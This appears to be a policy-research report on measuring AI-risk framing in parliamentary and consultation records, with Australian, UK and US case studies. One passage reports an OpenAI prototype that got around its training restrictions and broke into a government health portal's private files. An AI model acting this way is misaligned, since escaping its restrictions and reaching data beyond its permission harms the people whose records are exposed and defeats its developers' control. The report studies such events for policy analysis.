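To classify texts with a language model, researchers put the codebook in a prompt, ask for labels in a fixed format, and compare the labels with a sample that people have coded. Chueri and Törnberg had a model label whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what response the speaker wanted. They did not tell the model the speaker's party. They compared its labels with a person's coding of 538 speeches, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.89 on threats and opportunities and 0.88 on responses.

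Researchers disagree about how far to trust such labels. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models and found that all but the oldest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people did. But the three human coders worked without training or discussion, so that they had no more information than the models, and the researchers concede that a trained team would probably do better. Kunjar and colleagues' results support this. Their best model, a 2025 version of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced, reached a kappa of 0.63 on frames, which was slightly better than the human coders before they discussed their coding and much worse than the same coders afterwards.

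Small errors in labels can reverse a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels in about 31 per cent of cases. For classifying frames, the figure was above 65 per cent in some set-ups. The model labels led researchers to miss real effects more often than to find false ones. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect behind them. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but researchers still choose the model and the prompt. Human labels gave the best protection against false positives, and 100 of them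 worked better than 100,000 from a model.

Classifier errors distort counts of rare frames the most. In a check against 3,000 human labels, the classifier in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found 92.3 per cent of the political items but also flagged 20.7 per cent of the others as political. It therefore counted 1,543 political items where people had counted 1,287. If a classifier with the same error rates were run on 1,000 hearing statements, 20 of which concerned loss of control, it would find 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 200 others. About nine in ten of the statements it counted would be about something else, and the count would rise whenever hearings got longer, even if loss of control came up no more often.

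Researchers do not always validate measurements made with LLMs. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals. In 29 of the tasks, researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and in eight they reported no validation. If a prompt uses the term "AI risk" without defining it, whether job losses count depends on the model's interpretation.

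### Attention share and diversity

Once the labels exist, the simplest summary is the attention share of an issue or frame:

s_i = n_i / N

Here n_i is the number of statements on issue i and N is the number of all statements. Researchers who want to know whether a debate is broad or narrow usually combine the shares into Shannon's entropy, a measure borrowed from information theory:

H = −Σ s_i ln(s_i)

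H is zero when one issue gets all the attention, and reaches its maximum, ln(k), when k issues get equal amounts. Dividing H by ln(k) gives a score between 0 and 1. In *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014) compared this measure with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to detect monopolies. They preferred entropy because it reacts more to small changes when attention is already very even or very concentrated, as in a hearing where nearly everyone talks about benefits.

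The breadth of a debate may affect how much attention an issue gets. In the 1950s, Americans discussed nuclear power mostly as scientific progress, much like beneficial-use framing. In the late 1960s the debate widened to include accidents, health and weapons, and public opinion and policy soon changed. Boydstun and colleagues also cite evidence from debates on capital punishment and the war on terror that a greater variety of frames led to more attention in the next period. If AI follows this pattern, warnings would enlarge the whole debate, and talk of benefits could grow along with talk of risks.

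Entropy does not show which frame dominates. A hearing with 80 statements on benefits and 20 on risks has the same entropy as one with the reverse. Lewallen (2026), in *Big & rich*, adds that many different mixtures of categories give almost identical values, and proposes measuring separately how many categories appear and how evenly attention is spread among them.

### Why one share falls when another rises

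Suppose a committee holds two hearings on AI, and a researcher labels every statement as being about risks, benefits or something else. If the second hearing is twice as long as the first, it can include more statements about risks even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

| Statements | First hearing | Second hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 20 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Benefits | 60 (60%) | 130 (65%) |
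| Other | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The risk share fell from 20 to 15 per cent, although members heard ten more statements about risks. The benefit share rose by the same five points, and entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

This happens because shares must add up to one:

s_risk + s_benefit + s_other = 1

A falling share does not prove displacement, because when one share rises, the others together must fall by the same amount. The risk share falls whenever statements about risks grow more slowly than statements in general. Here they grew by 50 per cent while the total doubled. The problem is worst with only two categories. A researcher who sorted every statement into "risk" or "benefit" and compared the two shares across 50 hearings would always find a perfect negative correlation, because the shares add up to 100 per cent.

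Parliamentary records show the same effect. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, speeches mentioning AI or automation rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. The share of these that mentioned work rose from 18 to 33.8 per cent, so the share left for every other aspect of AI, including safety, fell from 82 to about 66 per cent. But those other speeches rose from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent of all speeches. Someone who looked only at the debate about AI might conclude that jobs had crowded out other concerns.

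Allowing a text more than one label partly avoids the problem. Chueri and Törnberg recorded whether a speech contained a threat, an opportunity or both, so the two percentages could rise together. When they counted mentions of responses instead, the shares again added up to 100 per cent, allowing for rounding: 55.2 for enabling and investing in AI, 21.8 for regulating or restricting it, 20.6 for training and 2.3 for compensating workers. These figures show that lawmakers who discuss AI and work mostly want more AI, but not whether calls for investment reduced calls for restriction.

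### Counts, ratios and time lags

Counting risk statements per hour adds to what their share shows only when the pace of statements varies between hearings. If the first hearing lasted two hours and the second three, members heard ten risk statements an hour both times, and the share fell because speakers made more statements an hour about other things. If the second lasted four hours, the rate fell to 7.5, but speakers made 50 statements an hour in both hearings, so the hourly rate is just the share multiplied by 50. To learn whether a parliament spends more time on risks than it used to, a researcher should also count risk statements or hours per year, which can grow without other topics getting less time.

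Log-ratios compare two frames directly:

ln(n_risk / n_benefit)

The log-ratio of risks to benefits is ln(20/60), or −1.10, for the first hearing and ln(30/130), or −1.47, for the second, so risks fell relative to benefits. A third subject cannot affect this measure. If the first hearing had also included 100 statements on data centres' electricity bills, the risk share would have halved to 10 per cent, but the log-ratio would still be −1.10, so a researcher could tell that benefits had not caused the fall. Statistical models of shares often use a version of this, the logit, which is the log-ratio of one category to everything else. Like shares, log-ratios can fall under coexistence, so they need raw counts beside them. They are also undefined when a frame never appears, which is common for loss of control, and the small number that researchers add to avoid this can determine the result.

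Neither remedy shows what came first. Models with time lags use last month's talk of benefits to predict this month's talk of risks:

R_t = a + φR_(t−1) + βB_(t−1) + e_t

R_t and B_t are the numbers of statements on risks and benefits in month t, a is a constant, and e_t is whatever the model does not explain. The term φR_(t−1) accounts for busy months tending to follow other busy months. A negative β means that months with more talk of benefits tend to precede months with less talk of risks than expected, which is consistent with displacement. A positive β fits carriage better, and a β near zero while both series grow suggests coexistence. Schiff's 2024 study of AI frames used time series to investigate this kind of influence.

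Such models need long records, and a committee that holds six hearings on AI in a year provides too few data points. A researcher who pools several committees has to assume that they behave alike. A common cause, such as a planned AI investment bill, can also produce the pattern.

### Do submissions show what organisations believe?

All these methods measure what people wrote or said. Many researchers also treat a submission as a statement of what its author wants. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), which examines responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, calls this use of submissions well established. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested the related assumption that a model's reading of a submission matches the concerns its author reports elsewhere.

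The study covers 857 submissions to the Commission's AI consultations between February 2020 and April 2021. For 348 of these, the respondent had also answered a questionnaire. A language model, Qwen3.5, scored every text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability, meaning that people can find out why a system made a decision. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with intraclass correlations, which measure the consistency of repeated scores, between 0.994 and 0.996.

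The model's text scores hardly matched the survey answers. The correlation between the two was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, and even the rights correlation accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. An individual respondent's two scores could differ by around four points in either direction on a five-point range. The model's rights score also correlated almost as well with survey answers on explainability (0.16) as with those on rights, so it may have been measuring general worry. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then rewrote the prompt to ask the model to predict the survey answers and gave it worked examples, but the correlations were still only between 0.05 and 0.16.

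The mismatch arose partly because the prompt asked whether a text "talks about" safety risks, while the survey asked how strong the concern was. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety expressed concern about it. A human coder given the same prompt might well have produced the same mismatch, though nobody tested this.

The questionnaire is also a limited benchmark for text scores. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina describe a 0–5 scale of how concerned respondents were, but the European Commission's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) asked how important each listed concern was, from 1 to 5. Some respondents used little of the scale. EDRi's *AI Consultation Response* (2020), from a European network of digital rights groups, gave 5 to five of the six concerns and 4 to the other. When answers cluster at the top, there is little variation for a text score to match. The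 list covered safety, rights, discrimination, unexplained actions, compensation and accuracy. It omitted loss of control and misuse, although respondents could add other concerns in up to 500 characters.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that the mismatch varied by type of respondent. They put the text and survey scores on a common scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score. The 38 business associations had an average gap of +1.00, so they sounded more concerned in their texts than in the survey, while the 15 public authorities averaged −0.70. The averages for academics, non-governmental organisations, citizens and trade unions were also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Neighbouring countries tended to have similar gaps, though this result weakens after correction for the number of tests.

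These gaps are relative to the other respondents, so an association would score +1.00 if its text expressed average concern and its survey answers expressed much less concern than average. The less concerned answers might even be more strategic than the texts, since the questionnaire went on to ask whether AI needed new rules. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that associations stress risks in public to look responsible, and that authorities hold back to avoid seeming alarmist, but they say that their data cannot establish motives. The survey was not private either, since the Commission told respondents that it would publish their answers, although they could withhold their names. Length could also matter, because a long position paper has more room to mention safety, rights and transparency than a short comment.

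So a submission is poor evidence of how worried its author is, and a questionnaire may not be much better. This is less of a problem for studying agendas, because officials and committee members also read the text without knowing how worried its author is. If a business association devotes three pages to AI safety, those pages are part of what the committee received. Finding out whether the association wanted anyone to act on them requires other evidence, such as how it lobbies once a bill with safety duties appears.

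## Terms of reference and consultation papers: Australia and the United Kingdom

People making submissions answer questions that someone else has written. In 2023 the British government asked for views on a "pro-innovation" way of regulating AI, and in 2024 the Australian Senate asked about the adoption of AI. Many documents trace the Australian case from the Senate's question to the government's plans for a law, so it is possible to see roughly where each risk dropped out.

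### What the Senate asked

*Introduction and background* (2024), the first chapter of the final report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, reprints the committee's terms of reference. The Senate asked the committee to examine the "opportunities and impacts for Australia arising out of the uptake of AI technologies" and listed seven items. Three concerned opportunities: trends in adoption, uses that benefit people, the environment or the economy (such as health and climate uses), and ways to foster a responsible AI industry. The other four concerned harms or responses to them: the risks of adoption ("including bias, discrimination and error"), foreign approaches to reducing AI risks, threats to democracy, and damage to the environment.

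By that count the terms do not favour benefits, but the words "uptake" and "adoption" make them narrow. The Senate asked about harms that follow when people start using AI, and its examples were the faults of a tool that works badly. That focus does not cover dangers that can arise earlier, such as a developer losing control of a model before it has any customers. Still, the word "including" left room for other dangers, and witnesses could also raise them under the item on foreign approaches, because governments had begun discussing those dangers with each other.

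The terms shaped the layout of the report. The first risk heading in the chapter on regulation, "Bias, discrimination and error", is taken word for word from them. The committee devoted an interim report to elections, and the Senate moved the final deadline from September to November 2024 so that senators could see how AI affected the American election. The recommendations followed the terms much less closely. Of the 13 in the final report, three concern copyright and payment for creative work and three concern people at work, subjects the terms don't mention.

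### Where catastrophic risk went

The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, a web page by an Australian advocacy group, describes the group's submission, which covered misuse and loss of control. The group asked for an AI safety institute to test advanced systems, and for import rules that would require safety screening of synthetic DNA. When it summarised the terms of reference for its supporters, it listed only the items on risk. Greg Sadler, its chief executive, testified on 16 August 2024, the same day as Google. Harmony Intelligence, an AI safety company, made an opening statement. Senators therefore received evidence on the most severe risks in both submissions and testimony.

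The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the report's second chapter, has 38 paragraphs on risks. Fourteen are about privacy and data security, seven about bias and error, and four about "frontier AI models and catastrophic risks". The first of these four defines frontier models as systems that could severely threaten public safety, for example by helping to design chemical weapons or by "evading human control". The other three cover the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia and other countries signed at a British AI safety summit in November 2023, and Australia's commitments under it. They draw on Good Ancestors' submission but do not explain how anyone might lose control of an AI system or how likely that is. The chapter does not mention Harmony Intelligence. Near its start, it quotes a Law Council of Australia submission that ties "existential risks" to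 concerns about what it means to be human, which is a different subject from human extinction.

At the end of the chapter, the committee gave its own view. It repeated that frontier models might threaten public safety and global security, giving "the ability to design chemical weapons" as an example, and called the prevention of "problematic and catastrophic purposes" a key consideration for regulation. These conclusions covered misuse but omitted the risk of models evading human control, which the committee had included in its summary of the evidence about 120 paragraphs earlier. The committee gave no reason for the omission.

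Catastrophic misuse dropped out one step later, since none of the 13 recommendations names it. In the first three, the committee called for a single new law on high-risk uses of AI, a principles-based definition of "high-risk" with a list of examples, and the inclusion of general-purpose models on that list. The third would have put testing duties on the models that worried Good Ancestors, but the committee justified it by citing the developers' secrecy, market power, use of copyrighted and personal data, and "disappointing avoidance" of senators' questions. In the same chapter, the committee noted in one sentence that several participants wanted a body such as a safety institute to oversee AI, but it did not recommend one.

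*Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024), a report in the advertising trade magazine AdNews, opened with the inquiry's warning of "catastrophic harm". The committee had quoted that warning from the Bletchley Declaration but left it out of its recommendations. Anyone who judged the legislative agenda by the headline would have thought the subject had advanced much further than it had.

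### The senators who disagreed

Senators McGrath and Reynolds of the conservative Coalition, then in opposition, objected in their *Dissenting report* that the committee wanted too much law. They argued that an AI act would inevitably hold back private-sector productivity, which was barely growing, and should be a last resort for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. They cited forecasts of 200,000 new jobs and up to $115 billion a year for the economy. This is a clear example of beneficial-use framing, and the senators gave their reasons openly, so the majority could answer them.

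The same senators, though enthusiastic about AI's benefits, described it as an unprecedented threat to cyber security and privacy, warned of foreign states using it to target Australians, and called the government's inaction "a disgrace". They repeatedly said that policy should protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions, but loss of control over AI systems does not clearly fall under any of these four.

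The independent senator David Pocock thought the majority had asked for too little. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) called for a bill on mandatory safeguards in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. Pocock relied on Sadler, who had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre was "focused on the adoption of AI" and so had a requirement that competed with safety. Sadler wanted an institute on the British model to consider "frontier safety risks with next generation models". Sadler's evidence matches Schattschneider's point about institutions, because the government had a body for spreading AI but none for the risks of the most advanced models. Pocock's comments show that the evidence could support recommending a safety centre.

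### The government's own guardrails

The government had begun its own consultation in June 2023, before the Senate set up its committee. Its discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, was about reducing risks, but it also asked which forms of governance would support the development and adoption of AI. It argued that Australians were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not trust it. The paper drew 510 submissions.

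The committee's chapter on regulation summarises the government's interim response of January 2024, in which ministers accepted that existing rules did not deal adequately with frontier models and promised to act in line with the Bletchley Declaration on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". They also said their overall objective was to maximise AI's opportunities. Most of the practical work, however, was to concern "legitimate, but high-risk settings", as was the work of the temporary expert group they appointed in February. Legitimate settings include hospitals and recruitment agencies but not the planning of an attack, and a model that evades its developers is dangerous in any setting. Some respondents had already warned that an approach based on levels of risk could miss unpredictable dangers, particularly from general-purpose frontier models.

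In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" on testing, transparency and accountability for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. One reason it gave for acting before harm occurred was AI's potential to cause "catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation". It asked how its definition of high risk should apply to general-purpose models, and offered three legal routes: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law, or passing an AI act for the whole economy. The Senate committee recommended the third in November.

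No such act followed. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the government as relying on voluntary guidance instead. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left existing laws as the main protection. In the chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government promised a regulatory environment that "provides certainty to business" and laws aimed at particular harms where needed. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* quotes the plan's commitment to monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise". The guardrails had been designed to prevent harm in advance, so the plan changed the principle of regulation as well as its legal form.

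The Australian Government (2026) answered the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, and described uses in health, disability care, education and work. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted or rejected the call for an AI act. It did not use the word "guardrails" or mention loss of control. But it did describe a new AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years, that would test frontier models and advise ministers but "will not be a regulator".

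Jay, a software engineer who runs an AI safety centre in Sydney, had written to the committee. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he welcomed the institute but complained that the government had ignored the two most important kinds of risk: destructive misuse of highly capable models, and models that evade human control. He argued that an official reply about adopting nuclear energy would surely discuss physical safety. Jay is right about loss of control. He slightly overstates the case on misuse, because the government mentioned a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI and said that security agencies would work against the most serious risks, though only in a few lines of a long list. He also notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was meeting the government in Canberra that same day to discuss cyber and biological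 risks, so officials were evidently hearing about such dangers by other routes.

### Testing the explanations

Benefit framing explains little of what happened inside the committee. The majority heard the Financial Services Council warn against red tape and a digital industry group urge reliance on existing laws, but still recommended the most far-reaching of the three legal options. The Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, a separate chapter on AI's benefits, influenced the recommendations less than copyright or work did. If praise of AI's uses had crowded out discussion of risk, it should have affected bias and privacy too, and it did not.

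The wording of the terms explains only a little more. It may account for the space the report gives to bias and elections. But musicians, writers and trade unions won six recommendations on subjects the Senate had not listed, so a risk could reach the conclusions without being listed in the terms.

Attention to other risks more likely kept loss of control out of the recommendations. The committee wrote that it had spent a significant amount of its time on general-purpose models and their developers, and the chapter describes at length how Google, Meta and Amazon avoided questions about their training data. Complaints about training data involved identifiable victims and uncooperative companies that senators could question in person, while people worried about loss of control could offer only a forecast. Even so, the record cannot show that senators would have recommended anything on loss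 of control if copyright had never come up. They may also have thought that putting general-purpose models on the high-risk list would deal with frontier risks, whatever reason they gave for the listing.

The frame looks more important in the second disappearance, when the government dropped the guardrails. Two of the three goals in the National AI Plan are to "capture the opportunity" and "spread the benefits". In September 2025 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, wrote in Startup Daily's *Aussie! Aussie! Aussie! AI! AI! AI!* (2025) that Australia could "squander the enormous benefits of adopting early" or use AI to strengthen its manufacturing. Concern about competitiveness also weighed against the guardrails. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended against rules stricter than those overseas. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, describes a government under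 pressure from "numerous influences", including AI companies that had approached it.

But the ten guardrails covered biased hiring tools as well as weapons, and all of them failed together. The one measure aimed at frontier models, a safety institute, survived and received funding. If benefit advocacy had worked especially against the most severe risks, the institute would have been more likely to fail than the guardrails on lesser harms. Benefit framing probably helped to defeat binding duties of every kind. Showing how much it helped would require ministers' correspondence and successive drafts of the plan.

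### The same slogan in July and November

The Australian government changed course twice in 2026, and the order of events makes it possible to distinguish the effect of beneficial-use framing from other causes. On 10 July, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on the website of the independent MP Kate Chaney, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, divided the government's safety work into everyday harms and frontier risks. The government was therefore treating frontier risk as a separate category by then, but little of its planned law addressed it yet.

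Five days later, the Prime Minister of Australia announced in *AI in Australia's interests* that Parliament would legislate "Australian Standards for AI" early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* calls this a significant change of policy. Most of the announcement's detail concerned electricity, water and the location of large data centres, along with protection for artists. On safety, it mainly promised further consumer priorities. When ministers published those priorities on 20 July, the Australian Government argued that Australians had to be confident in AI's safety if the country was "to fully realise these benefits". The priorities covered online duties of care, privacy, workplaces and consumer protection.

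In September OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its models had broken into a government website in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a prototype had got around its restrictions during training and reached private files on a health statistics portal. OpenAI sent its warning to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day. No Australian organisation had adopted the model, so the Senate's 2024 phrase about harms "arising from the adoption" of AI would not naturally have covered the breach. In October, White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had apologised to members of parliament's new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

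On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls throughout development and deployment, rapid notification of incidents, and significant penalties. *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (White) adds risk assessments and regular disclosure of companies' safety frameworks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider making companies report "misaligned behavior", a danger that none of the Senate committee's 13 recommendations had named. These are still plans, and the government has agreed only to consider the duty to report misaligned behavior.

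Albanese's language had hardly changed. In July he wanted Australia to shape the future "rather than letting the future of AI shape us". In November he said the task was to "make sure that we shape AI, rather than AI shape us", and he still spoke of AI's potential benefits and the need for public acceptance. The prime minister's department's official inquiry into the breach, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, also presents its findings as help for a government that wants to maximise AI's benefits. The frame stayed the same while the contents of the planned law changed, and the obvious difference between July and November is the breach. Jones and Baumgartner's account predicts this kind of sudden jump, but the change also fits a simpler explanation, that the evidence for such risks was weaker in 2024.

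### The United Kingdom's pro-innovation consultation

The British government put its preferred frame in the title. In the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), a consultation that opened on 29 March 2023, it asked for views on seven parts of a "pro-innovation approach":

1. principles for all sectors, including safety and transparency
2. a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to those principles
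3. central functions to coordinate regulators and monitor risks that cross sectors
4. education and awareness for consumers, businesses and regulators
5. the allocation of legal responsibility among the firms that build and use a system
6. the regulation of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build
7. a sandbox, in which firms can try out products under a regulator's supervision

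None of these questions covered whether the approach itself was right, and none mentioned misuse or loss of control. Respondents could still raise either risk under the sixth question, and they didn't have to accept the government's approach to reply. But the questions made some answers easier than others. A regulator could draw on its daily work to comment on a duty to have due regard to principles, while a researcher who wanted limits on dangerous models had to turn that into an opinion about foundation models in general.

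The government received 409 responses and also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings. It said it used the roundtables to reach people it might hear from less often. The topics it mentioned were marginalised communities, public trust, citizens' perspectives, smaller businesses and open-source developers. The roundtables widened the debate about present harms and the costs of regulation, though the technical workshops may have covered other topics.

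The UK government's response of 6 February 2024 nevertheless discussed highly capable general-purpose systems at length. It sorted their risks into harms to society, misuse, and the autonomy of systems that might escape human control. The government expected that every country would eventually need legislation, and it set out a case for binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. But it would not legislate until it understood the risks better and had reason to think voluntary measures were not enough. The Law Council of Australia described this approach to the Senate committee as a continued emphasis on "voluntary measures directed to AI developers", with existing regulators in charge.

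The UK government's response covered the severe risks although its consultation had not asked about them by name. The most likely reason is the international Bletchley summit on frontier AI, which the government hosted between the consultation and its response. Most of the Australian report's passage on catastrophic risk also came from the summit. In both countries, the summit had more influence on whether domestic documents covered loss of control than the wording of the domestic questions did. In Kingdon's model, this would be one venue supplying problems to another.

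In Britain, the pro-innovation frame affected the remedy more than the naming of the danger. Ministers named the danger but postponed the duty. In April 2026 Australian ministers funded a body to test for the danger without naming it. British members of parliament largely accepted their government's framework. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed regulating AI sector by sector. The Labour government elected that July said it would introduce an AI bill, and parliamentary committees were examining the subject again in 2026.

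## Written submissions: what organisations ask for

Almost anyone may send a written submission, but organisations with policy staff can answer far more consultations than an individual can. If talk of AI's benefits pushes out talk of its dangers at this stage, the effect should show in who writes and what they ask for.

### Who writes in

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counts the respondents to Australia's 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI, a 2024 US request for comments on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and Colombia's consultation on its 2024 draft roadmap for ethical AI. It covers only governments that publish the comments they receive, which excluded Canada. Australia received 510 submissions and published 447, the US agency received 326, and Colombia's ministry received 73.

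| Type of respondent | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms (in Colombia, the private sector) | 106 (24%) | 30 (9%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit groups | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 30 (7%) | 9 (3%) | no such category |
| Public bodies | 5 (1%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
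| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total published | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The way each government ran its consultation probably explains some of the differences. Colombia's ministry kept its form open for just over a week, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia's consultation lasted two months and overlapped with the royal commission's report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to respond.

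Firms and trade associations sent 30 per cent of the published Australian submissions and 12 per cent of the American ones. These figures are a poor guide to how much officials heard about benefits, because a company can write mainly about risks and a citizen can praise AI. In the American consultation, for example, anonymous individuals argued strongly for open models.

The balance also depends on which submissions a researcher keeps. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. They excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals, and then removed unreadable files and duplicates from mass campaigns. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments. An official who read only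 the long comments closely would therefore hear more from businesses than from any other group.

Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies use written comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, as some scholars fear. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and over three times as many legal ones. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the labour, with firms relying on informal sources and associations using law and government documents to engage regulators.

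Researchers disagree about how much comments change policy. Tran and colleagues cite some work finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, and other work finding at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In one study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also lobby, testify and talk to the press, so their written comments are only part of what officials hear from them.

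### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and in February the White House asked the public for ideas and received 10,068 comments. NITRD, the federal office that published the comments, says the plan is meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Respondents therefore knew that the government saw AI as a competition and regulation as a possible obstacle.

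Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the comments by six "worldviews":

- Accelerationists want speed, competitiveness and less regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability in how companies build and use AI.
- Open AI innovators want open-source models and shared data.
- Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
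- Supporters of public interest AI want to protect rights, inclusion and the people whom AI may harm.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition with other countries.

The three researchers had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read each comment, identify the type of organisation behind it, and assign a primary and a secondary worldview. In a trial, Gemini agreed with an OpenAI model on the type of organisation about 99 per cent of the time and on the worldview about 85 per cent. It also marked 485 comments for removal as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that asked for data centres in Utah and another that called AI a huckster's scam. That left 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech", which included venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The researchers also read 45 submissions closely, including all 16 from Big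 Tech.

The technology companies and their investors mostly asked for public investment in energy and computing, one federal standard instead of varying state laws, and voluntary rules. They rarely argued for safety. Anthropic, the main exception, wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and build up tests for national security risks. It also wrote that companies like itself "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

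In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, even Anthropic wrote about theft and hostile states but did not raise the possibility of an AI system that its makers could not stop. Carvão and colleagues also count Intel as a safety advocate because of its proposals for secure hardware and data privacy, which might make a stolen laptop less dangerous but have little to do with catastrophe.

### What the labels mix together

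The instructions given to Gemini make it harder to tell whether companies talked about loss of control. They listed typical phrases for each worldview, and "containment" appeared under both safety advocates and national security hawks. Safety researchers use the word to mean keeping an AI system from escaping its restrictions, while in foreign policy it means limiting the power of a rival state. The instructions also required Gemini to consider the reason for a phrase as well as the phrase itself, so the overlap may have caused few errors, but Carvão and colleagues did not report a full comparison with human coders that would show how many.

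Another instruction, which probably matters more, required Gemini to label any comment that stressed American leadership in a global contest as the work of a national security hawk. The government had asked for ways to preserve American dominance, so most companies had reason to write in those terms. Each comment received at most two labels. If a company wrote about beating China, cutting regulation and testing dangerous models, the first two subjects could use up both labels, and its request for testing would not be counted. The method therefore probably understated how often companies raised safety.

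The civil society group is even harder to interpret. It included individuals, universities and campaigners, but also every trade association, whatever its industry, and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. If a hospital association asked for faster approval of diagnostic tools, its comment would count as civil society, even though it advocates for benefits to its sector. Anyone who used the totals to compare benefit advocates with their critics would therefore count many advocates as critics.

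The size of the civil society group is also misleading. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, separately analysed the same comments in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and counted 9,313 submissions from individuals. Over 90 per cent of these were extremely short and hostile, and about 95 per cent concerned AI and copyright, often its effects on artists. Most of the submissions that Carvão and colleagues classified as civil society must therefore have come from members of the public. Their account of a civil society that wants bias audits and legal redress rests mainly on the few advocacy and academic submissions they read themselves.

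The finding about Big Tech is sounder, because 16 documents were few enough for three people to read. IFP's analysis also supports it. IFP found that developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. These results describe what the companies asked for, which may differ from what their staff believe.

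Other organisations did send the White House hundreds of proposals about risk. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. About one in eight (605) concerned gathering evidence about AI's risks, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure. Organisations asked for standard tests of advanced models, outside audits, a system for reporting incidents, research into how models work, and proper funding for a body such as the AI Safety Institute.

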